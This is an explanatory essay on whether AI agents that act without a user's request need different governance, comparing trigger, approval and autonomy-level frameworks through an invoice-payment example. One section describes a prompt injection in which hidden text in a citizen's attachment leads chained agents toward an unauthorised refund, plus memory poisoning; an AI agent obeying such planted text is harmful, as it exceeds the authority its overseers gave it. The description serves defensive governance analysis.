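# When AI acts without being asked: a difference in kind or in degree for AI governance?

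## What it means for an AI system to start an action

An AI system acts without being asked when it begins a task that no person requested at the time. Examples include an assistant that sorts a mailbox every night, a program that drafts a repair when a monitoring tool raises an alarm, and a system that is given a general goal and works out when something needs attention. People still set limits in advance by writing the goal, granting the permissions and fixing the budget.

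Starting an action without a user's prompt is a recent practice for systems that run on large language models (the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). *Building effective agents*, the AI company Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, assumed that an agent begins with a command from a human user or a conversation with one. Microsoft likewise described the agents in its Copilot Studio product as answering a user's question or message, and in the same notice promised triggers that would let them react to a new document or an incoming email. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* announced automations for the company's coding agent that a person configures once and that then run on a schedule, on an event, or when another program calls them. Research has moved more slowly. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) notes that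 the usual agent designs and benchmarks still assume that a developer formulates the task.

People disagree about whether this change calls for different rules. Some see it as a threshold at which laws and company controls should change. Others see it as one more step in autonomy, the degree to which a system operates without human involvement. Still others think that who started an action is the wrong thing to measure. The disagreement is hard to follow without names for the parts of such a system.

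### From a reply to a loop

In the simplest case of a firm using AI to help with its suppliers' invoices, an employee pastes an invoice into a chatbot and asks for a draft payment. The employee's message is the prompt. The model's answer is a prompted reply, in this case text giving the supplier's name, the amount and the reference. No money moves until the employee sends the payment through the bank's website.

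A tool is software that lets a model's reply have an effect outside the conversation, for instance by searching a ledger, sending an email or creating a payment. The model itself produces only text, and a program around it runs the tools. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of how legal frameworks describe these systems, sets out the cycle. The program calls the model and reads the output as a request to run a function. It runs that function against an outside service, adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and calls the model again, until some condition ends the cycle. For an invoice, the first pass might look up the supplier, the next compare the amount with the original order, and a later one create the payment.

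This program is the agent loop, and an agent is a model with tools that runs inside such a loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In older automation, a programmer has written the path in advance. Anthropic calls such systems "workflows" and uses "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process, usually up to a stopping condition such as a maximum number of passes. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, explicitly use verbs like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without implying that the software has intentions, and that is a sensible way to read them throughout the subject.

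### Triggers, standing instructions and limits

The loop needs a trigger to start it. In a chat, the trigger is a person's message. It can also be a clock, an event such as the arrival of an email, or a call from another program. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains how event triggers work in Copilot Studio. When the event happens, the trigger sends the agent a payload, which is a message with details of the event and instructions for handling it. The agent then picks one or more actions in response, but only from those its author has already defined.

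A run that starts this way needs a standing instruction, which a person gives once and which applies to many later runs ("when a supplier's invoice arrives, prepare the payment"). Claude Code's scheduled tasks (called routines in April 2026) store this instruction as a saved prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, a trigger shows only that an authorised session stored the prompt ahead of time. The saved text is therefore "not live user input" and can't count as consent to anything the agent does during the run. Telling an agent to do a job is a separate act from permitting a particular step, even when the same person would gladly do both.

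Designed parameters are the limits that people set in advance: goals, permissions, budgets, and the cases in which the system must stop and ask. They include the tools, permissions and systems within the agent's reach, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the action space. The owner of a scheduled task in Claude Code sets the action space by selecting code repositories, a level of network access and connections to outside services. Owners can also set it by neglect, because a new task includes every service they have already connected unless they remove some, and the agent can both read from and write to those services.

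An approval step is a point at which a person must confirm an action before it takes effect. Products differ in which actions require one. Among the 30 widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues documented at the end of 2025, some command-line tools asked for approval before editing a file or running a command, while several browser agents asked only before risky actions such as logging in or paying. In the mode that Claude Code's cloud tasks normally use, a classifier (a second model) allows or blocks many actions that would otherwise wait for a human. The classifier can stop an action, but it is not an approval step because no person confirms the action.

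Stopping an action is also different from undoing it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that designers decide whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can reverse it depends on the action. For example, anyone can delete a draft, but a bank transfer to the wrong account is much harder to get back.

### Four questions inside one phrase

The term "AI-initiated" tends to combine four facts about an action: who set the goal, who started the run, who chose the action, and who could stop it before it took effect. For the firm's invoice agent, these facts vary with how the firm sets it up.

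| Set-up | Who set the goal? | Who started this run? | Who chose the action? | Who could stop it before it took effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A person asks for a draft payment and sends it | The person | The person | The person, who decides to send the draft | The person: nothing moves until they send it |
| **B.** A person asks the agent to pay an invoice, and it confirms first | The person | The person | The person, who asked for this payment; the agent fills in the details | The person, at the approval step |
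| **C.** A person asks the agent to pay the month's invoices, and it does so without confirming | The person | The person | The agent, invoice by invoice | Nobody, unless someone is watching and interrupts |
| **D.** An incoming invoice wakes the agent, which prepares the payment and waits for approval | Whoever wrote the standing instruction | Nobody in the firm: the email's arrival did | The agent, as a proposal | The approver |
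| **E.** An incoming invoice wakes the agent, and it pays anything under £500 | Whoever wrote the standing instruction | Nobody in the firm: the email's arrival did | The agent, under a rule that a person wrote | Below £500, nobody, unless someone is watching and interrupts |
| **F.** Told to keep supplier accounts in order, the agent decides when to look and what to do within a budget | A person in outline; the agent fills in the particular aims | The agent | The agent | Within the budget, nobody, unless someone is watching and interrupts |

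All six could run on the same model. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user's oversight habits and the product's design.

The terms are clearest when they refer only to who started the run. A human-initiated action is then part of a run that a person started with a specific request, as in A, B and C, and an AI-initiated action is part of a run that no person asked for at the time, as in D, E and F. But "AI-initiated" overstates the model's role in D and E. A supplier's email matched a rule, which started the loop, and the model had no part in the decision to start. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines proactivity on this basis. A timer that a user sets in advance "speaks first", but the rule fully determines when it fires, so the system has made no proactive decision. By that definition, F differs from E more deeply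 than D differs from C. The definition can also count an agent as proactive in the middle of a run that a person requested, for instance when it decides whether to carry out a vague request or ask what the person meant.

*Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) criticizes the same looseness in research on human-computer interaction, where people apply the word "proactive" to both simple reminders and systems that anticipate a user's goals. Product designers sometimes draw the line elsewhere. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a scheduled task can usually publish a new web page, visible only to its owner, without asking, whether the run started on schedule or the owner clicked "Run now". The agent must ask first if the run was started by another program's call or an event in a code repository.

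Set-up D has a close counterpart on the market. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox and, when an invoice arrives, extracts the details, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice for a human supervisor to review. If it can't identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and asks. If the supervisor tells it to create a new supplier record, that record stays blocked until a person clears it. Microsoft lists as a limitation that the agent doesn't post documents to the accounts. A firm can also add workflows that hold a change until another user approves it.

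Little separates D from E in practice. Microsoft plans eventually to make optional some steps in the payables process that are compulsory in the preview. If the supervisor's reviews are among them, a firm could move towards E by changing a setting. Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, already permits something similar. Staufer and colleagues report that approval is the default when a user creates an agent, but that agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it.

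This small change of setting alters the human job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a scheme for security software, draws its critical distinction between a person approving each action and a person defining an envelope in advance and supervising what happens inside it. The £500 limit is such an envelope, though a loose one by that scheme's standard, which admits only reversible actions with bounded consequences. The limit caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments, and it doesn't make them reversible.

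### Starting an action and carrying it out unapproved

In C, a person starts the run, and money then leaves the account without anyone confirming the payment. In D, no person starts the run, but someone must approve each payment before money leaves. A rule that covered only AI-initiated actions would therefore apply to D and not to C, even though only C's payments go unchecked. A rule about missing approval would apply to C instead.

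Schemes that put AI systems in a single order don't classify this pair well. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of how AI use affects people's standing at work, summarises one such scheme from Meurisch and colleagues (2020). In that summary, reactive systems need a user's input, proactive systems act without an explicit request but leave the actual actions under the user's control, and autonomous systems act without prior confirmation. D is plainly proactive. C doesn't clearly fit any category, because it needs a request, like a reactive system, but skips confirmation, like an autonomous one.

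Common definitions of autonomy tend to focus on whether a system needs approval rather than whether it starts its own work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a low-autonomy agent as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints, which makes C more autonomous than D even though D begins unasked. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, finds that researchers grade autonomy by the agent's task performance, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent. None of these criteria directly measures who started the run. The omission is clearest in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines a user as whoever "issues an initial request" and illustrates all five of its levels with the same request. The levels differ in the user's part in the work after it has begun. That is reasonable to measure,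 but a system's score on such a scale doesn't show whether it starts its own work.

### Three meanings of "a difference in kind"

Someone who calls the move to AI-initiated action a difference in kind may be making a claim about mechanism, about responsibility or about rules.

The mechanism claim is that the system works differently once no person starts the run. *Mind The Gap* makes a similar claim about a different change, the step from a chatbot to an agent. It calls this a "structural, architectural difference in kind" because a loop now carries out what the model writes. That distinction separates the chatbot in set-up A from the agents in the other five, regardless of what starts them. The same paper defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and its execution, which would group C with E and F. *Proactive Service Agents* draws its line between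 a fixed trigger and the system's own judgement. All three are reasonable technical distinctions, but none divides the set-ups by who started the run, which would put A, B and C on one side and D, E and F on the other. A defender of the threshold has to show that the change of trigger matters in its own right, or defend one of the other lines instead.

The responsibility claim concerns who should answer for the result. If an employee sends a mistaken payment in set-up A, the obvious answer is the employee. In set-up E, it might be whoever wrote the £500 rule, the firm, or the company that built the agent. Some would say that responsibility is diluted among them, and others that it hasn't shifted. Microsoft states in its documentation that its agents "only act based on their author's design and instructions". Taken at face value, that would make the author responsible however the run began.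 But this is a vendor's description of its product, and it doesn't specify who bears the cost of a mistake.

The rules claim is that law or company policy should treat the two sides differently. Its strictest form is a bright line, a rule that applies fully on one side of a stated point and not at all on the other. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue for new rules without that line. They contend that the European Union's AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among the people who build and deploy it. They conclude that agents strain all of these assumptions and that policymakers "will need to change course, and soon". Their argument covers any system that takes actions towards complex goals with limited oversight, which can include an agent that a person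 prompts, as in C, as well as one that an email triggers.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Payroll software that starts itself at the end of each month works differently from a clerk with a chequebook, yet few people think the employer is no longer responsible for the wages. Conversely, lawmakers can set the voting age at 18 because a clear threshold is easy to apply, without believing that citizens change overnight. *Mind The Gap* is a mixed case. It argues that there is a difference in mechanism and concludes from this that regulators should spend less effort on the model's supposed agency and more on auditing the developer's decisions about which functions the loop may call, which services it can reach, and how tightly a sandbox confines it.

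The claims also need different evidence. Engineering documents can mostly settle how a run starts, but they can't show that the firm should face a new legal duty when an email replaces an employee's request. That requires showing that harm, or people's ability to prevent it, changes with that switch, or that drawing a legal line there would be worthwhile for its simplicity alone.

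## The case for a sharp threshold

Most writers who see a sharp threshold in recent AI place it where software starts to carry out what a model writes, where a machine takes over decisions that people used to make, or where an output changes something in the world. All three can happen in a run that a person asked for, so none of them depends on what triggered the run. The arguments still bear on AI-initiated action, because each offers a reason why the absence of a request might matter more than it did with older machines.

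### The loop as a difference in kind

Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego, postgraduate researchers in law and engineering, based *Mind The Gap* on a comparison of how eleven regulatory and industry documents define agentic AI. They checked the definitions against technical documentation from six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft. One mistake they found repeatedly was to treat autonomy as a quantity. The US standards agency NIST, for example, describes arrangements of people and AI that run from fully manual to fully autonomous, and the EU's AI Act has similar wording. Osmond and Jego call this the "levels of autonomy" fallacy. Their argument runs as follows:

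1. A language model by itself only produces text, however capable it is.
2. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a loop that carries out what the text asks for.
3. Adding the loop changes the structure of the system. Taking people away from a chatbot, one by one, would never produce the same thing.
4. A chatbot and an agent therefore differ in kind, and a scale of human presence misdescribes the difference.

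They support the third step by comparing two models. In their view, a huge, state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model is "highly agentic" once it runs in a loop with permission to write to a database. They therefore think the G7 countries were wrong to aim their guiding principles at the most advanced models.

If the break lies in the loop, regulators should inspect what developers build around the model. Osmond and Jego include the loop's permissions, its sandbox, the system prompt (the developer's standing text instructions) and the access controls on data. The UK's data protection regulator has warned that an agent's purposes might be too wide, or that it might have access to more personal data than it needs. Osmond and Jego reply that this happens only when a developer has failed to restrict the agent's access. An auditor can compare a list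 of permissions with the agent's intended job, but nobody can check a system's supposed judgement that way. Osmond and Jego also doubt tests that compare a fixed output with a known answer, because an agent may take a different route to the same goal each time it runs.

Their description of the machinery is accurate, but their conclusion is narrower than the word "fallacy" suggests. Agents that have a loop can still differ in how much they do unsupervised, just as cars that have an engine differ in power. Osmond and Jego's own wording allows for this. Their proposed definition of agentic AI includes "minimal human intervention", and they complain that regulators who reserve the term for "Level 4 or 5" systems create a safe harbour for "Level 3" agents. Both phrases require a scale. A defender can accept that and keep the threshold if it marks only the step from no loop to a loop, but then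 all the invoice agents in set-ups B to F are on the same side of it, whether an employee or an email started them.

Osmond and Jego draw a narrower line by defining autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step. Set-up C is clearly autonomous by this definition, because the agent pays the month's invoices without confirming. Set-up D is harder to classify. An incoming invoice triggers the agent and the payment then waits for approval, so the payment isn't autonomous. But by then the agent may have searched the ledger and opened the original order without asking anyone, and those are function calls too. The definition applies to individual calls, so it can describe a whole system only by a proportion, such as three tools in forty that need approval, which makes the system's autonomy a matter of degree.

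That may be a strength, because each call either waited for a person or didn't, and a log can record which. A regulator could require a person to confirm every call that moves money, without deciding how autonomous the agent is overall. That rule would be a bright line. It would cover C but not D, and it would also cover E, in which the agent pays any incoming invoice under £500.

Osmond and Jego give the threshold view little support on the question of who starts a run. They deny that machines take initiative, and they answer the Bank of Singapore's claim that its agents "independently start tasks" by pointing out that the software is inert until an event triggers it. Someone who draws the threshold at the trigger can accept this, because the case for drawing it there doesn't depend on initiative. If a timer calls a chatbot at two in the morning, the chatbot produces text that has no effect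 until someone reads it, but if the timer calls an agent with access to the firm's bank account, the money may be gone before anyone arrives at work. An employee's request used to guarantee that somebody had thought about the job at least once before anything happened. In C, an employee still knows that payments are about to go out, but in E nobody requests or approves them, so a payment can leave without anyone at the firm having considered it. On this version of the argument, the threshold lies where both the request and the approval are missing.

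### Handing over judgement

Rohde (2026) argues in *Delegation Without Living Governance* that agents take over decisions that earlier machines left to people. The steam engine replaced physical work and the computer replaced calculation, but people still decided where the goods should go and what the figures meant. Rohde contends that agents replace the "continuous selection of actions under uncertainty", the many small choices by which someone pursues a goal as conditions change. A chief executive may set a company's strategy, but if a system carries it out through thousands of decisions that nobody reviews, the executive's authority becomes nominal.

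The argument is that legislatures, auditors and courts write rules in advance and correct mistakes afterwards, which works only if people can follow events in time to intervene. Agents make thousands of decisions, each in milliseconds, in sequences that no committee could reconstruct, let alone review as they happen. Rohde concludes that delegating judgement to them is a "structural break" and that rules fixed in advance can no longer govern outcomes. Rohde proposes overseeing the system continuously while it runs.

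New jobs around the system wouldn't restore the old position. If an AI manages a company's supply chain, people may find work as monitors and exception handlers, but in Rohde's view they are "servicing a system that has already decided". Similarly, with the invoice agent in set-up E, an employee who deals with invoices over £500 and the occasional complaint has a real job, but doesn't decide whether the firm pays the other invoices.

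Rohde supports the claim about speed with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Norbert Wiener established that a controller needs timely observations and that delay makes control worse. Rohde also cites W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Rohde reads as requiring a regulator to match the complexity and speed of whatever it regulates. But Ashby's law is usually understood to be about the range of responses available to a regulator, so the claim about speed rests mainly on Wiener.

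Speed alone doesn't distinguish agents from other software, however. Rohde cites trading systems and recommendation algorithms as software that develops strategies nobody programmed. Both were making decisions faster than any committee could follow long before language models had tools, so if speed marked the threshold, software crossed it years ago. By contrast, an agent that pays thirty invoices a day is slow enough for a clerk to check every one, even if an email starts each run.

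Rohde could reply that a trading program picks from a few kinds of order, while an agent with general tools picks from a range of actions that nobody can list beforehand. That is a better account of what is new, but it makes the argument depend on how much discretion the system has. A firm can widen an agent's discretion one tool or one budget increase at a time, so a defender of a sharp threshold would still need to show where it lies.

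Rohde's one practical case concerns cyberattacks in 2025. People selected the targets and approved each escalation, while agents chose how to probe the defences, which weaknesses to exploit and when to pause. The people saw summaries and approved recommendations without understanding in real time what the system was doing. Rohde presents the case as illustrative and anonymised, so it is weak evidence. People also started the operation, so if they lost control of it, they did so despite having requested it and approved each escalation. This suggests that handing judgement to an AI and letting it act without a request are separate changes.

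A structural break is also in some tension with Rohde's account of how systems go wrong, which is through drift. On this account, small changes in incentives reinforce one another until they produce an outcome nobody chose, and the last decision before the accident gets the blame. A defender of the threshold can reconcile the two by arguing that the break is in what people have handed over, and that drift can follow once people no longer make the small choices. But regulators who accepted both points would have to monitor a system's direction over time as well as when it crossed the threshold.

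### A refund that no official decided to pay

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make a similar claim without relying on speed. They call the move from assistant to agent a "governance inflection point". An assistant helps a person reach a decision, which the person then carries out. An agent takes the person's place within a defined scope, while people design the scope and handle exceptions. A credit model that scores an applicant, for instance, differs in law and in risk from an agent that rejects the application and records the refusal.

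Their main example is a system that handles citizens' grievances for a state revenue department in India, under the authority of a local revenue officer called a tahsildar. An intake agent reads each grievance and its attachments. A department agent looks up the land record and the file history and drafts a response. An action agent updates the record, sends the notice and, where the rules allow, refunds fees of up to 5,000 rupees.

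A citizen files a grievance with a scanned attachment containing text that a person can't see but the model can read. The text states that the matter has been settled in the citizen's favour and orders a 5,000-rupee refund. The intake agent includes this in its summary. The department agent accepts the summary as true, prepares to close the case and requests the payment from the action agent, which has the refund tool. No component has malfunctioned, but the agents have treated a sentence in an attachment as an instruction, and it has gained apparent authority from each agent that passed it on. The department is about to pay a refund that no official decided to give.

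The example illustrates the distinction between augmenting and substituting. With an assistant, the same hidden text could have produced the same bad draft, but an official would have had to make the payment and could first have asked who had settled the matter and when.

The example gives less support for putting the threshold at the trigger. The arrival of the grievance starts the run, much as an invoice does in set-up E. Yet the agents would pay the same refund if an official opened the file and told them to deal with it, because the hidden text takes effect after the run has begun. The important factor here is the action agent's ability to pay without an official's decision.

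Darapaneni and colleagues also describe autonomy as a spectrum of six levels, from a model that answers prompts to a swarm of agents. They want organisations to choose a level for each type of task by weighing expected harm against the cost of human review. The spectrum has definite steps, although it seems to fit the view that autonomy is a matter of degree better than the idea of an inflection point. Systems at every level can access data and draw inferences. They gain the right to use tools at the third level, to take actions without a person at the fourth, and to delegate at the fifth. A defender of the threshold can accept that systems fall in an order and still argue that the step from the third level to the fourth is the one that matters, because the system gains a right it did not have before.

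Their repair of the refund system supports this reading. In the corrected design, an agent can hand on only the authority it already holds, and another check compares each action with the acting agent's own permissions. The department agent has no right to make payments, so it can't pass that right to the action agent. This makes the false refund impossible without anyone having to detect the attack. A genuine refund sent down the same chain would fail too, because the repair removes a permission and so returns the decision to a human.

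Their arithmetic gives a more gradual picture. Suppose that a task passes through *k* handoffs between agents, and that at each one there is a probability *ε* that the request goes beyond the authority of the agent making it. If nothing checks these requests, the chance that the final action is out of bounds is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*.

With *ε* at 8%, the result is 8% for one handoff, 22.1% for three and 48.7% for eight. If a check at each handoff refuses a share *d* of the excessive requests, the formula becomes

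1 − (1 − *ε*(1 − *d*))^*k*,

and with *d* at 95% the figure for eight handoffs falls to 3.16%. A further check on the final action that stops 90% of what remains brings it down to 0.32%.

Darapaneni and colleagues chose these rates for illustration, and they note that the model treats the handoffs as independent, which would be wrong if one attacker controlled the input to the whole chain. The result is still informative because it shows risk building up with each handoff, without a jump that depends on whether a person or an email started the task. A defender of a sharp threshold might answer that the formula applies only to a chain that ends in an action. If no agent can act without a person, the probability of an unauthorised action by an agent is zero however long the chain is. That reply is fair, and it puts the threshold at the permission to act.

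### From advice to action

In *From Recommender to Actor*, Rashid (2026) looks for the point at which a model's output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world. The paper covers systems that began by retrieving and summarising documents and can now also call software functions. In an accompanying essay, *When the Machine Starts to Act* (2026), Rashid traces the question to installing Claude Code on an isolated virtual machine. Rashid expected suggestions but got a finished spreadsheet and a working website.

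Earlier systems recommended actions, and a person carried them out. Rashid argues that the resulting delay was valuable because it gave people time to notice that a recommended action was wrong, illegal or premature. Agents that call tools can retrieve information, reason and act in a single process, and so remove what Rashid calls "the human interval between knowing and doing". When an output is performative (itself an act), people have delegated authority to the system, and advice about how to treat information is no longer enough. Rashid gives four criteria for telling when this has happened, which the table applies to set-up E.

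| Criterion | What it asks | A £400 payment that the agent makes without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal efficacy** | Can the system change something outside itself? | Yes. Money leaves the account. |
| **Autonomy** | Does it choose the means, or follow a precise instruction? | In part. The agent matches the supplier and the amount, but a person wrote the £500 rule. |
| **Irreversibility** | Would the consequences be hard to undo? | In part. The firm can ask for the money back, with no guarantee of getting it. |
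| **Moral salience** | Does the action matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust? | Slightly, unless the mistake leaves a small supplier unpaid. |

Only causal efficacy has a yes-or-no answer here, while the others come in degrees. Irreversibility is especially hard to establish because it depends on events outside the software. As Darapaneni and colleagues observe, a recipient may already have read an email by the time the sender recalls it. Because such traits are gradual, Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes describing each system by a profile of its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. These profiles allow comparisons between systems without a single cut-off.

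This makes it difficult to base a threshold on all four criteria. If an output counts as an act whenever it has some amount of each, the threshold is very low, and an agent that moves a colleague's meeting may cross it. If an output must have enough of each, somebody has to decide how much is enough. Rashid's defender can point out that the law often does this. Drink-driving limits, for example, are useful even though blood alcohol rises continuously. But such a limit supports the rules claim, that a line would be practical, and does not prove that there is a difference in kind.

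Rashid's account is more convincing if causal efficacy alone determines whether controls on action apply and the other three criteria guide how strict they should be. An output that changes nothing outside the conversation would stay under the rules for information, and any other output would need controls in proportion to the system's discretion, the difficulty of undoing the result and what is at stake. This fits Rashid's recommendation that people should be able to reconstruct how an action came about, and to interrupt or reverse it where possible. It also fits the recommended limits on what systems may do, under which some actions need confirmation, some go to a more senior person and some are prohibited.

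None of the four criteria concerns who started the run. The payments in C meet them about as fully as those in E, even though an employee asked for the month's invoices to be paid. D still has the human interval, because the approver can stop and think before the money is sent. However, Rashid's argument gives some support to the view that the trigger matters. A request is also an interval, one that comes before the run, and a person who has to ask for a job may realise that it shouldn't be done at all. When an email starts the agent, that opportunity is lost. How much this matters depends on how often people used the opportunity, and an employee who asks the agent to pay invoices every Friday may not have given the request much thought.

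### Harari's espresso machine

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known public statement of the threshold view. In *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (World Economic Forum, 2026), a recorded talk at Davos, he said that AI is "not just another tool. It is an agent." A person decides whether to use a knife on salad or on another person, and Harari described AI as a knife that makes this decision itself. He argues that people decided how to use every earlier technology, whereas AI can learn, change and decide without them. He concludes that anyone who expects to control AI as people control tools has misunderstood it.

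Of these arguments, Harari's comes closest to drawing the line at who starts the action. In *Historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), an interview in Korean Air's magazine Morning Calm, he was asked what counts as AI and gave the example of an espresso machine. An ordinary machine is only automatic, but it would be AI if it told him that it had observed him for several weeks, concluded that he would want an espresso, and made one before he could press the button. He was more explicit in The Rich Roll Podcast's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), where he said that a machine that makes coffee in a pre-programmed way and never learns anything new isn't AI. A coffee maker on a timer therefore doesn't qualify, even though nobody presses a button in the morning. Among the invoice set-ups, F is closest to his example of AI, because the agent works out for itself when the accounts need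 attention. D and E, in which an email triggers a rule, are closer to the timer.

The magazine's interviewer, the evolutionary biologist Dayk Jang, objected that people can reject an AI's suggestions, and that AI finds means to a goal without setting the goal. Harari replied that recommendations are powerful in themselves, since drivers in a city like Seoul now follow a navigation app with little thought. This answers the first half of the objection better than the second, because the drivers still choose their own destinations. Harari's espresso machine suggests a stronger reply. Someone presumably built it to please its owner, so it didn't set its ultimate goal, but it did choose a particular aim and when to pursue it. Set-up F does the same when it turns "keep supplier accounts in order" into a decision to chase one supplier today. How much goal-setting this involves depends on how vague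 the original instruction was, which is again a matter of degree.

Harari's examples also put the threshold earlier than current agents. On The Rich Roll Podcast, he counted the social media algorithms of the 2010s as agents because they decided what billions of people saw. The companies set the goal of increasing engagement, and the algorithms found that anger and fear were effective ways to do it. In Myanmar, he argued, their choices contributed to the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya. If he is right, software that decides for itself could do enormous damage before anyone had connected a language model to a tool. This makes the threshold more important, but it also means the threshold can't be the recent change from prompts to timers and events.

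Defenders of a threshold disagree about whether AI learns while in use. Harari's claim that AI can "learn and change by itself" is close to what Osmond and Jego call the myth of learning and memory. They explain that the internal parameters of the model in a typical agent stay the same while it is in use, and that what looks like learning is a program adding stored notes to the model's input text. They are right about the mechanism, but Harari's claim can still hold for the system's behaviour. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine the grievance system's intake agent taking a false "fact" from a poisoned attachment and storing it, namely that refunds of a certain kind need no review. The system could then handle every later grievance of that kind differently, so a system its owner approved in January may behave differently in June although nobody has changed the model or the standing instruction.

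Harari told Morning Calm that machines creating things without human involvement is probably fine when the product is coffee, and that the serious cases are medicines, weapons and new ideologies. The coffee machine and the weapons system would both act before anyone pressed a button, so even for Harari, the importance of acting unasked depends on what the system can do.

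## The case for a scale

Engineers who study how people work with machines have treated automation as a matter of degree for almost fifty years, and many of the schemes that now classify AI agents borrow their method. On this view, an invoice agent that starts when an email arrives has somewhat more autonomy than one that waits for an employee's request, so it needs somewhat stricter controls but not a separate body of rules.

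### Ten levels for an undersea arm

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a human operator and a computer could divide the work of controlling remote-controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. In an experimental system at their MIT laboratory, an operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, pulled on it and measured the resistance. If the nut was still attached, the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any time by pulling a control stick.

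An arm like that is neither manual nor fully automatic. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that systems "were either automated or they were not". Shneiderman (2020) reprints the ten levels in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4, it offers a complete set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7, it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8, it informs the person only if asked. At level 9, it "informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to". At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

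Set-up D, in which the invoice agent drafts a payment and waits, is at level 5. Set-up E pays small invoices without waiting, so it is at level 7 if it reports every payment and at level 8 if a clerk has to look them up. A firm could also choose level 6, which none of the six set-ups uses, by letting each payment go out at five o'clock unless someone objects.

None of the ten levels specifies who gave the computer its task. This hardly mattered for the undersea arm, because an operator set it to work, but it matters more when an email can start an agent.

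Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four, one for each part of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They rated the automation of each part separately, from low to high. In set-up A, the employee gathers the information by pasting in the invoice and later makes the payment, while the chatbot does most of the analysis. In D, the agent gathers and analyses the information and proposes an action, but a person controls whether it happens. In E, the agent does all four parts for small invoices.

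Under this model, an email trigger only automates noticing that an invoice has arrived, which is part of gathering information. Smoke alarms and fuel warning lights automated other kinds of noticing long ago, and few people felt that they had given up control. A defender of the threshold can reply that a smoke alarm leaves the response to people, whereas the agent in E notices the invoice and pays it. That is true, but the concern is then about automating all four parts together, and a firm can increase the automation of each part gradually.

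Researchers in the same field have also criticised the levels. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's own remark in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected". EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* covers a journal issue on the subject. In that issue, David Kaber of North Carolina State University listed the complaint that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. Sheridan added that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

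Shneiderman objects to a single scale from human control to automation because it implies that more of one must mean less of the other. A surgical robot is a counterexample, since its automation lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. Shneiderman therefore plots automation and human control on separate axes. Mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Both devices go off without anyone asking them to at the time, yet nobody would regulate them alike. A scale meant to guide regulation must also measure what a system can do to people.

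### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adapts the ladder to language-model agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role and illustrate them with a request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

1. An operator plans the work and does most of it. The agent helps on demand, for instance by summarising a document.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any point.
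3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and has no other means of involvement.

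Consultants and approvers are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user in both roles. It may ask a consultant what the report should look like, but by the time it contacts an approver, it has already settled on a casual document in bullet points and asks for a yes or no.

Even at the lowest level of autonomy, an agent may watch the user work and suggest a search query that nobody asked for, as long as it does nothing more until the user accepts. This supports the scale view, because an agent can make suggestions unasked and still have very little autonomy.

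Feng, McDonald and Zhang also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their example agent has the same model, tools and environment at all five levels of autonomy. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. If they are right, better models don't automatically bring more autonomy, and a firm that has moved an agent up the scale can move it down again.

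They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent gained, say, a tool for changing a database. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, has adopted the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

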